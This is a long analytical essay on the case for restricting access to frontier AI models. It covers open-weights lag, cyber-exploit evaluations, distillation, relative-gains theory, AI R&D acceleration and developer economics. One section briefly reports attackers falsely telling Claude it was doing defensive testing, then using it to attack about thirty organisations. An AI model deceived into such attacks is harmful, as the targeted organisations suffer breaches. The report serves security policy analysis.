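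All the alternatives to controlled access in this comparison end with published weights. The developers who restricted their models in 2026 were mostly choosing between hosting a model for a few customers and hosting it for everyone. A provider can withdraw a hosted model, so the irreversibility term should be smaller, though still above zero because distilled copies would survive. A smaller term lowers θ and with it the threshold, which makes general release easier to justify. But customers of a hosted model don't get the privacy and control of running it themselves, so some of the benefits that Commey attributes to release also shrink.

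### How far open-weights models lag

An open-weights model is the substitute whose arrival is easiest to date, because its release is public. Anyone with the hardware and skill to use it waits at most until that release, and some may have found another route earlier.

For each major open-weights model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found when a publicly available proprietary model had first matched its score on a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weights model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Its lag was 93 days, counted from when Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The best American open-weights model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had been only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes the weights of a better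 model, so it is smallest on release day.

Raschka counts only proprietary models that the public could use and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The lag behind withheld models is therefore probably longer. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident, so the lag on private tests may be closer to what a user would notice.

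Estimates of the lag are somewhat longer for cybersecurity than for general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, scored where the best closed models had stood 6 to 7 months earlier. It used an Epoch AI index of about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working exploit. That July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had compared GLM-5.2 with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched a model released four months earlier, and on attacks against simulated networks it matched one released almost seven months earlier. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for the open-weight models of January to September 2025.

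AISI warned that these results did not predict whether open-weights developers would soon repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview had made in April. Zhipu repeated it with GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post by Anthropic's own researchers, reports that models as capable as Mythos Preview at building exploits arrived about five months after Anthropic announced it. AISI later found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic had launched Mythos 5 in June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November.

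These last two comparisons are the most useful for judging restrictions, because Anthropic had withheld both Mythos models from the public. Each time, the substitute took about five months to appear. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. That prediction therefore looks slightly too slow, at least for the first of them.

### An adequate substitute for what?

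A substitute can be good enough for one job and useless for another. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) summarises a joint test of Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, published on 23 July 2026 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. One part used 41 recent flaws in V8, a software engine that runs code in web browsers. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of the previous best open-weights model at 24%. But it never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable closed models reached that outcome on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

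The gap was smaller on a simulated corporate network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten.

An attacker who will settle for any weakly defended company can keep trying, so one success in ten may be enough. AISI estimated that a long run against a simulated network of this kind costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The simulated networks have no human defenders, who might notice the failed attempts. An attacker who needs a new way into a browser would have found Kimi K3 of little use in July, but by October GLM-5.3 could do part of that job. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page,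 GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes that users had not yet received into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

Woodward and Rogoyski mention two caveats about the July test. Kimi K3's overall score rests on a single benchmark, and the evaluators switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Because of the second caveat, the test overstates the gap between the closed models and Kimi K3 for an ordinary criminal. The closed models would have refused requests from someone without trusted access, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

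Hardware also divides the groups. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips for running Kimi K3, which a state agency can buy and a small hospital can't. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card catch up with the frontier within a year. A well-equipped adversary might therefore wait five months for a given ability, while a defender limited to an ordinary computer waits closer to a year. In Commey's terms, these would be substitution rates of about 2.4 and 1, which fits the condition for an adversary advantage. This is a rough inference, and the hospital could instead rent a hosted version if it were willing to send its data to an outside company. Commey regards both rates as unmeasured, because a model's release date doesn't show when any particular group manages to use it.

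### Deception, distillation and resold accounts

Some excluded actors don't need a substitute because they gain access to the restricted model itself. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing, used it to attack about thirty organisations and broke into a small number of them. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Anthropic did not sell to China at the time, so the embargo barely delayed this group.

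Distillation is slower than using the original model, but it leaves the copier with a model of their own. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying that involved thousands of accounts, which are hard to get when a developer admits only vetted organisations. A restricted release can therefore keep the original from adversaries and also lower their substitution rate, but Commey's equations include the lower rate only if the analyst enters it by hand. The effect on substitution can't have been very large for Mythos Preview, because Zhipu matched it at building exploits in about five months even though the public never had access to it.

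Less skilled attackers can also get resold accounts. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in attacks using AI agents since September. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access. The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but otherwise not new.

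In Commey's welfare model, at the central values, controlled access permanently keeps opportunists' misuse at 4% of its level under minimally restricted open weights. But one company's restriction holds opportunists back only until another developer, such as Moonshot or Zhipu, releases a comparable model they can use, though they may be slower than a state agency to do so. The welfare model therefore probably overstates the benefit of lasting control.

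### What a few months are worth

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that limits on AI models gain only a few months, which governments and companies should use to make society more resilient. One argument for this is that American developers already hide their models' reasoning from users to prevent copying, and Anthropic bars Chinese customers, yet the gap between closed and open models has not grown. Another is that the main training methods are widely known. A company that announces a model also shows its rivals what is possible and what to work on, even if it withholds the model. And people can get more out of a weaker model by improving the software around it or letting it work for longer.

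The first argument is weaker than it looks, because the gap might have shrunk further without those defences. But the measured lags are consistent with the conclusion. They also make lasting control hard to justify in Commey's simplified equations. A substitution time of five months is a rate of 2.4 a year, and with ρ at 0.35 a permanent restriction would then prevent only about 13% of the harm that sophisticated adversaries would do with immediate access. The restriction would be worthwhile only if the other effects of release were worth less than the harm prevented, or were harmful on balance. They might well be harmful on balance for a model that helps people make biological weapons, but that is much less likely for one that is mainly good at writing software.

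Five months can be long enough for repairs if people make them quickly. According to Glasswing's record, after more than five months maintainers had patched at most 39% of the open-source flaws reported by late May, so μ was about 1.1 or less. At that speed, and with a substitution time of five months, a three-month window succeeds about 18% of the time and a window with no deadline 31%. If defenders worked at Commey's rate of 2.5 instead, the three-month window would succeed 36% of the time, so somewhat more than doubling the speed of repair would achieve more than withholding the model from the public indefinitely.

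It is also unclear how much harm the delay prevented. A few weeks after GLM-5.3 came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos had leaked in April, with more security incidents but the same kind of risk. A wave of critical flaws followed in October, including the ones in PHP. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim, though nervously, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for what will be an expensive period for the software industry. The National Cyber Security Centre's description of faster and cheaper attacks fits his view. But GLM-5.3 appeared after Glasswing's partners had spent five months fixing their software, and a leak in April would have given attackers Mythos before most of that work had begun.

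## Keeping a lead over rival states and developers

A government that wants to keep a lead may withhold a model even from foreign customers who would never attack anyone with it. If the model makes a rival state's companies more productive, that state can pay for more research and weapons, while the seller gets only the fees. Both countries gain from the sale, but the rival may gain so much more that the seller's country ends up weaker relative to it.

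Suppose a sale earns the seller 10 units and leaves the rival 40 units better off. Let w be the loss to the seller's country for each unit the rival gains. The sale is then worth 10 − 40w to the seller's country, so refusing is better when w is above 0.25. This assumes the rival gets nothing if the seller refuses. If a substitute would give the rival three quarters of the benefit anyway, the sale adds only 10 units to the rival's gain and is worth 10 − 10w. Refusing is then better only when w is above 1, which means that each unit the rival gains hurts the country more than a unit of its own gain helps it.

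A rival denied access to a restricted model could realistically still get three quarters of the benefit over twenty months. It would lose the other quarter by waiting five months for an equal model, which is roughly the recent lag behind Anthropic's restricted models.

### Trade and security

An externality is an effect of a transaction on people who take no part in it. Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield applied the idea to security in *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993). Trade lets a country specialise in what it does well and buy the rest more cheaply, which frees workers and money for military use. Importers and exporters ignore the effect on other countries' safety because they don't pay for it.

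The externality hurts the seller's country when the buyer is an adversary and helps it when the buyer is an ally. Gowa and Mansfield therefore expected more trade within alliances than across them, and they found this pattern in data covering 80 years from 1905. Alliances had a stronger effect when the world was divided into two blocs than when there were several great powers. In the example above, w would be negative for an ally, and if it were −0.1, the same sale would be worth 14 to the seller's country.

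A developer that cares only about revenue would sell at any value of w, because it collects the 10 and its country bears the loss. This is the economic case for letting a government overrule the developer.

### How much a rival's gains matter

Political scientists disagreed for years about whether states care mainly about absolute or relative gains. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, argued that the answer depends on the constraints states face and not necessarily on their preferences. The main constraint in Powell's model is the cost of war. If that cost is low enough to make war a real option, a state refuses the smaller share of a deal because the other side may use its larger share to attack later. If the cost is too high, the other side can't turn its larger share into conquest, and both accept the deal. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains'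 Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) likewise argues that the degree of concern about relative gains should be explained rather than assumed.

On this view, w should be fairly low between the United States and China, because nuclear weapons make a war between them ruinous. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how AI could raise w. An AI system that could locate nuclear submarines or mobile missile launchers would weaken the deterrent that makes an unequal deal tolerable. An AI model that only helps a rival's banks raises w much less, though the rival's government can still use tax revenue from those banks to buy submarines.

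Another reply draws on Snidal (1991), *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, which found that concern for relative gains obstructs cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. Suppose a deal gives each of two states 10. A state that cares only about the difference between them gains nothing from it. But if there are ten states, and this one compares itself with the average of the other nine, its partner's 10 raises that average by only 1.1, so the deal leaves it 8.9 ahead. It will fall behind if it refuses such deals while the others make them.

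Grieco disputed this result in an exchange published as Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), objecting that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument. Snidal answered with a further proof that the effect of numbers did not depend on those assumptions. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns*, later argued that the analysis still rested on two inaccurate assumptions.

This dispute may matter less for frontier AI, because two countries develop nearly all of the most capable models. That is close to the two-state case, in which both sides of the dispute agree that relative gains obstruct cooperation. Snidal also allowed that such concerns could shape cooperation when a few states dominate. But many other countries buy AI, and the argument that relative gains matter less among many states applies better to them. If the United States refused to sell AI to Brazil or Indonesia for fear of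 their relative gains, it would mostly lose income.

### What a lead of three months amounts to

The nonprofit METR gives AI models and human experts the same tasks to measure each model's time horizon, which is how long the experts need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer m months ahead has a horizon 2^(m/3.6) times as long as its rival's, or about 1.8 times as long with a three-month lead and 3.2 times with a six-month lead.

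On this trend, the absolute gap in task length grows while the lead in time stays the same. If the leader can do 18-hour tasks when the follower can do 10-hour ones, then 3.6 months later they can do 36-hour and 20-hour tasks. The gap has grown from 8 hours to 16, but the follower still reaches each level three months after the leader. The lead in time compounds only if it helps the leader improve faster than the follower.

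Neither 1.8 nor 3.2 is a ratio of power. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check. The human times are closer to those of a new hire than to those of someone who knows the project. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. According to *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), horizons extrapolated from METR's data, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's.

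A more basic difficulty is that no measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) compares this to measuring temperature without a scale like Celsius, where one degree is always the same amount of warming. A factor of 3.2 might enable a model to break into a fully updated web browser, which would matter a great deal. It might also make no difference to a firm whose longest task the weaker model could already do.

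Hendrycks and colleagues expect a country's power to depend both on how capable its AI systems are and on how many chips it has to run them. A rival with a weaker model but many more chips could get more work done, at least on tasks that its model can handle.

### When models speed up AI research

A lead could compound if the leader's model did much of the work of building the next one. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, also from METR, mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months. If that happened, a developer that automated its research three months before a rival might be years ahead, measured at the earlier pace of progress, before the rival started.

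METR studied Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was already making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report METR's guess that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and convert it to a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. They now forecast that in 2027 AI will become good enough at research for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff.

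Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is hard to see from public models alone, because their results could also fit steady progress with a single jump at Claude Mythos. The faster trend is clearer when models that Anthropic has only used internally are included. Rivals who see only the public models could therefore underestimate Anthropic's lead.

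Suppose that a leader is deciding whether to sell. It starts three months ahead and works at twice the old pace for a year, which gives it 24 months of progress.

| What the rival has | Rival's pace | Leader's lead after a year, in months of progress at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| No useful AI | 1.0 | 15 |
| A substitute for the leader's model | 1.5 | 9 |
| The leader's own model | 1.7 | 6.6 |

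Withholding the model adds 8.4 months to the lead if the rival has no other useful AI, but only 2.4 months if it has a decent substitute. The pace of 1.5 is invented, and the other paces assume that Anthropic's experience would carry over to others, but a customer would probably get less from the model than its developer does. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than outsiders do.

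Bottlenecks may also limit the lead. If researchers spend half their time writing code and AI can't speed up the other half, even instant code only doubles their output. METR's Thomas Kwa makes a similar argument, though some colleagues disagree with the modelling. Judgment could be one bottleneck. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the tests useful. METR's study of Anthropic, however, found no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but outsiders can't properly check that conclusion because Anthropic had the details removed.

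METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", which makes the redactions a way of keeping a lead. A company that expects the gains from its research methods to compound has more reason to protect those methods than to withhold a finished model, because a rival that learns them can apply them to everything it builds afterwards.

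### The nonproliferation case

"Superintelligence Strategy", a paper on AI vastly better than humans at nearly every intellectual task, recommends a nonproliferation policy aimed at terrorists and small pariah states rather than at China. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They assume that all nations, including rivals, want to keep AI that could help make weapons away from terrorists and pariah states, as they do with uranium.

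Under one proposal, governments would track advanced AI chips and stop smugglers from diverting them, and developers would protect the weights of their strongest models against theft. AI companies would also detect and refuse harmful requests, much as DNA synthesis companies screen orders for known pathogens.

"Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on deterrence to restrain rival states. They argue that a state that came close to sole control of superintelligence, or lost control of it, would threaten the survival of the others. The others would therefore sabotage the project with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, and think it already exists. They also want states to compete, for instance by making their own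 chips.

A restriction likely to bring lasting dominance would give rivals a reason to attack, so a government that believes in this form of deterrence should want to keep its lead smaller than that. Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly how far the other has got, which is why Hendrycks and colleagues want transparency about data centres. A developer that keeps its best model in-house and redacts the evidence about it makes its progress harder to judge, so a rival might sabotage a project that posed no threat or fail to notice one that did.

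The nonproliferation part is also weak in practice, because within about half a year Chinese developers publish the weights of models that match the withheld American ones, and terrorists can download them. The shared interest in stopping terrorists may be real, but it hasn't yet led those developers to keep their weights private. Unless it does, an American restriction would do little more than delay terrorists' access to such models.

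*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) disputes more directly that a lead can last. It argues that governments should not drop safety rules to win a race, because the lead would disappear too quickly to justify doing so. It cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That figure is now old, and a two percent gap on a benchmark is as poor a measure of power as a ratio of time horizons. Still, the later lags support Abiri's point that rivals catch up within months.

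Abiri disagrees with Hendrycks and colleagues less than the titles of their papers suggest, since all of them want governments to keep biological weapons out of reach. They differ mostly over competition. Abiri thinks national security comes from good rules about a technology that everyone will soon have, and doubts that being first is worth much. That doubt will be much harder to maintain if AI comes to automate AI research, because a lead of even a few months could then decide who stays ahead.

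### Openness in a research race

Keeping discoveries secret also affects how fast everyone works. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models several laboratories in one country that compete for a prize while their research endangers all of them. When findings are private, each laboratory has reason to move too fast, both because it wants to win the prize before the others and because it doesn't account for all the danger its own research adds.

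Now suppose that every laboratory publishes its findings immediately. They all work from one shared frontier, whose position depends on their average research effort, z. They arrive at the same time, T(z), and face the same hazard, H(z). A laboratory that works harder brings forward its rivals' arrival as much as its own, so it can't get ahead of them by speeding up. It also takes the full increase in danger into account, because it is fully exposed to the shared hazard.

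In a stylised model with three laboratories, removing only the contest between them leaves them devoting 0.33% of their effort to research. Publishing everything lowers this to 0.06%, the share they would choose if they coordinated. These percentages shouldn't be taken as forecasts, but the first is more than five times the second, and most of the research effort that remains after the contest ends is due to danger the laboratories don't count.

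The result depends on every laboratory publishing all its findings. A laboratory that keeps some back again has a private reason to speed up. A foreign laboratory could also read the published findings and add its own in secret, so a government that worries about relative gains would hesitate to require openness only at home. The result applies to sharing research findings, and selling access to a finished AI model reveals far less about how to build one, so a developer can sell to everybody and still race in secret.

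### Why one developer's restraint achieves little

The sale in the earlier example is worth 10 to the seller and 40 to the rival. If two developers, A and B, have equivalent models and only one sells, it earns the whole 10. If both sell, they earn 5 each, and the rival still gains 40 because a second copy of the same ability adds nothing. Each developer also loses w for every unit the rival gains, perhaps because a stronger rival state has stronger AI companies. The table gives each developer's revenue minus this loss, for two values of w.

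| Decision | Rival's gain | A's and B's payoffs if w = 0.2 | A's and B's payoffs if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both withhold | 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Only A sells | 40 | 2 and −8 | −10 and −20 |
| Only B sells | 40 | −8 and 2 | −20 and −10 |
| Both sell | 40 | −3 and −3 | −15 and −15 |

When w is 0.2, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by selling whatever B does: it gets 2 instead of 0 if B withholds, and −3 instead of −8 if B sells. B is in the same position, so both sell and end up worse off than if neither had.

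When w is 0.5, A prefers to withhold as long as B does too, because it would lose 10 by selling alone. But if A expects B to sell, it does better to sell as well, losing 15 instead of 20. Restraint can now last, provided each developer trusts the other. Stronger concern about the rival therefore doesn't guarantee restraint, which could end if A hears a rumour that B is about to sign a contract.

One developer's restraint preserves some of the lead if the other's model is worse. Suppose B sells a model that gives the rival a gain of 30, and A's better model would take all the sales and raise that gain to 40. A would earn 10 by selling and add 10 to the rival's gain, so withholding is worthwhile only if w is above 1, as in the earlier example with a substitute.

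Developers face a similar problem over how fast to build. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a petition by more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies for an international framework that could slow development. The signatories say that competitive pressure prevents any company from slowing down alone. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a two-company race for its experiments. In each round, an unsafe choice earns a company 2.4 instead of 1.0 if the other company is careful, and 2.0 instead of 0.6 if it isn't. The risk from unsafe choices grows with their number but takes effect only at the end, and a company that finishes behind escapes it.

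Facing the same choice repeatedly can help developers keep restricting access, because one that sells today may find that the other starts selling tomorrow. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* gives a standard example in which two players each lose 1 per round if both cooperate and 5 if neither does, so over three rounds each loses 3 or 15. But it adds that the game changes entirely if one side can eliminate the other. A developer or state that expected its next model to give it a decisive lead would have little reason to worry about retaliation in later rounds.

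If both developers are subject to its law, a government can solve the problem between them by forbidding both to sell. It then faces the same decision as a single seller, but with its own value of w. If B is in another country, the government can restrain only A, and the rival still gains 40 whenever B sells.

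## Lost sales, and when they stop being a reason to release

In the examples so far, a developer that refused a customer lost only that customer's fee. The main economic objection to restrictions is that developers lose more than this, because they depend on each model's sales to pay for the next model and for the data centres that run it.

### The objection to delay and small markets

Dean Ball, who advised the Trump White House on AI in 2025, made this objection in June 2026, when the government had begun to decide which companies could use the newest models. Willison (2026) quoted two points from Ball's *35 thoughts on what has happened and what America should do*. The first is that a developer earns back much of the enormous cost of training a frontier model in the few months after general release, before competitors catch up and margins fall, so every week of delay shortens that period.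 The second is that companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell to nearly the whole world, and nobody would spend $100 billion on one to serve a hundred approved firms.

Suppose a model costs 1,000 to train and earns 200 a month, after running costs, until competitors match it six months later. It earns 1,200 in total, for a profit of 200. If the developer has to wait a month before selling and competitors still arrive on the same date, the model earns only 1,000 and makes no profit. The June executive order allows 30 days of government vetting, which would be long enough to eliminate the profit in this example.

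The argument depends on whether delaying the release also delays competitors. If they need six months from the day of release to catch up, the developer still earns 1,200, but a month later. Rivals who copy a model's answers are closer to this case, while rivals who do their own research would probably catch up at about the same date whenever the model is released.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before listing its shares, so outsiders can compare Ball's argument with one developer's figures. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported the following results from the prospectus.

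| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | 144% | 47% |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

The adjusted margin leaves out share-based pay and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter, most of it an accounting charge. The company had borrowed money through notes that convert into shares, and when its value rose, it had to record the increase in the notes' value as a loss. The size of the net loss therefore doesn't show that Anthropic can't afford to turn customers away.

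Anthropic also has plenty of cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash flow for the first half of the year at a positive $3.9 billion and said it still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised. A month's delay would not have stopped it from training its next model, though a developer with less money might have had to cut back.

But investors supplied that money because they expected very large sales, and here Ball's second point is stronger. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, which equals thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) adds that this total excludes another $150 to $175 billion of estimated computing payments. The plan isn't absurd, since the payments are spread over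 years and Anthropic's revenue was twelve times higher than a year earlier, but it requires much more growth.

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time, and that its margins would suffer badly if demand slowed. With an adjusted margin of 15% and unchanged costs, losing 15% of revenue would eliminate the adjusted profit. A government order that excluded foreign customers could easily cause a loss of that size.

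The accounts contain less evidence that margins collapse within months. Price cuts and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, or 3.5% of third-quarter revenue. Nolan suggests competitors' lower prices may be the reason. The adjusted margin fell mostly because of expensive computing. These totals combine old and new models, though, so a successful launch of one model could hide a steep fall in what another earns.

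Mowshowitz attributes the slower growth partly to Anthropic's models losing ground to OpenAI's in practical use over the summer. If he is right, customers switch quickly when a developer no longer has the best model, as Ball's argument requires.

### When computing capacity is scarce

A company that sells ordinary software can serve another customer at almost no cost, so it loses profit whenever it turns one away. AI is different because each answer takes up time on expensive chips. The policy writer Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that this greatly weakens the commercial incentive to serve a large market. If a developer has too few chips for everyone who wants its newest model, serving a customer in one country means not serving somebody elsewhere.

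Suppose a developer has enough chips to supply 100 units of service, and customers want 150 units at a price of 10. It sells 100 units and earns 1,000. If it excludes customers who together want 30 units, the others still want 120, so it still earns 1,000. If it had enough chips for 200 units, the same exclusion would reduce its revenue from 1,500 to 1,200. It would lose 300, less whatever it saved by not serving those customers.

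The result changes if the developer can raise its price or rent more chips. Suppose demand falls by 10 units for each increase of 1 in the price, and the excluded customers make up a fifth of demand at any price. A developer with 100 units could sell them all at 15 each before the exclusion, but only at 12.5 each after it. If the developer instead kept the price at 10 and rented chips to meet the other 50 units of demand at a cost of 8 each, the exclusion would reduce its sales by 30 units and its profit by 60.

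| Situation | Income before the exclusion | Income after it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, price stays at 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 100 units, price rises until demand is 100 | 1,500 | 1,250 | 250 |
| 100 units plus rented chips, price stays at 10 | 1,100 | 1,040 | 60 |
| 200 units, price stays at 10 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 300 |

Income means sales minus the rent for extra chips, and the last line leaves out what the developer saves by not serving the excluded customers. A chip shortage therefore makes excluding customers free only if the developer was charging less than it could have. If it was already charging as much as it could, it loses nearly as much as a developer with spare chips, because demand from the excluded customers helped keep the price up.

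AI developers seem to do some of each. Leicht describes repeated shortages in which they cut back services and struggled to keep subsidising consumer subscriptions. Anthropic was so short of chips that it sought capacity from its rival xAI. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst says a company facing a shortage can limit use, make new customers wait, or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive capacity from others. The first two options match the top line of the table, and the last matches the third.

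In the third quarter Anthropic was buying computing under short-term contracts, which it says costs significantly more than its long-term supply. It blamed its operating loss mainly on this computing. Excluding a customer would have saved it some of its most expensive computing, though it did not say how much more it paid, so the 8 in the example is invented. Anthropic was also cutting prices and granting discounts at the time, which suggests that it wasn't simply turning away customers who would have paid full price.

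Lost sales also depend on how much demand the developer turns away. In the example, it can refuse orders for up to 50 units before any chips sit idle. An embargo on a few countries might stay within that limit, but selling only to Ball's hundred approved companies almost certainly would not. If those companies wanted only 20 units between them, sales would drop from 1,000 to 200.

Scarcity may also end, since Anthropic is spending hundreds of billions of dollars to add capacity. Part of that is for its own data centres, under a programme called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to replace the costly short-term supply. Once it has paid for those chips, refusing a customer will save little more than the electricity, so Anthropic will lose close to the full price of the sale. An embargo that cost nothing in 2026 could therefore become expensive in 2028, even if its terms stay the same.

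Leicht expects the shortage to get worse instead, because AI that did the work of human employees would need enormous amounts of computing. Greater efficiency mostly makes last year's abilities cheaper, while the newest models have become more expensive to run. It is hard to say which effect will be stronger. Leicht allows that a new market has some value to a developer even during a shortage. The developer gains a foothold for when it has more chips, goodwill from the government there, and extra demand that supports its prices.

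### Selling access or using the model in-house

A developer that withholds a model can still earn money from it by building its own products. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* (July 2026) argues that the best choice depends on the size of the developer's lead. If one or two companies are far ahead, they should sell access at a high price. If several are level, competition will push the price down, and the money will go to whoever builds the best products or owns the chips.

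The article places OpenAI and Anthropic between these cases, with a narrow lead over perhaps five other serious competitors. Such a company may do best to keep its strongest model to itself and use it to build products that others can't match with older models. Both companies already sell their own products, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and would eventually compete with their customers anyway.

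A narrow lead isn't enough to produce this result. Suppose accounting software costs its makers $10 a month per customer, and the developer's model reduces this to $8. The developer can charge the makers $2 per customer for access, or sell its own accounting software for just under $10 and keep about the same $2. If a competing developer then offers a model that reduces the cost to $8.50, the most that anyone will pay for access to the better model falls to $0.50, and so does the developer's advantage in selling its own software.

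Keeping the model private is more profitable if the developer's lead in products outlasts its lead in models. Businesses dislike changing their accounting software, so a developer that wins customers during a five-month lead may keep them for years. Some uses also lose their value when other firms can do the same thing. A model that predicts share prices is worth most when only one firm has it, because other firms acting on the same prediction would move the price first.

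The case for selling access depends on how many uses the model has. If a hundred industries like accounting each had a million customers, selling access to all of them at $0.50 each per month would bring in $250 million over a five-month lead. A developer that could enter only four of these industries itself would earn $10 million in the same period. To make up the other $240 million at a monthly profit of $1 per customer, it would have to keep all four million customers for five more years. It would also have to learn four trades that its customers already understand, and each industry it entered would give companies in the other industries a reason to buy from its competitors.

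The developer could avoid most of this loss by refusing access only in the four industries it enters and selling to the other ninety-six. A profit-seeking developer is therefore more likely to refuse access to particular business rivals than to withhold a model from everyone. But a selective ban may be hard to enforce if firms in the excluded industries can get access through someone else.

A company can also use a model in-house for research. In Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic plans to have AI carry out AI research and states that it will lose to rivals if it fails at this. A company can use a model for research and still sell access to it, unless it has too few chips for both. If chips are short, research can use those that excluded customers would have occupied, so excluding customers costs the company less. Exclusion could even be a net gain if a small lead in automated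 research grows into a large one.

In an interview that July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, rejected the idea of hoarding the best models. "I want to put that in everyone's hands," Big Technology quotes him as saying. "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing." His position also suited OpenAI's finances, because withholding the best models from the public would probably eliminate most of what developers earn from selling direct access, at a time when investors are judging those developers. Weeks earlier, OpenAI had limited a model to government-approved customers, though it had objected to making the restriction permanent. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put new models on general sale since then.

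### Copying and the time to earn back the cost

Distillation gives a developer a commercial reason to choose its customers, because a few of those who pay for its model may also be collecting the model's answers to train a cheaper competitor. Leicht argues that no company can easily recover all its research spending in the six months before somebody distills its model.

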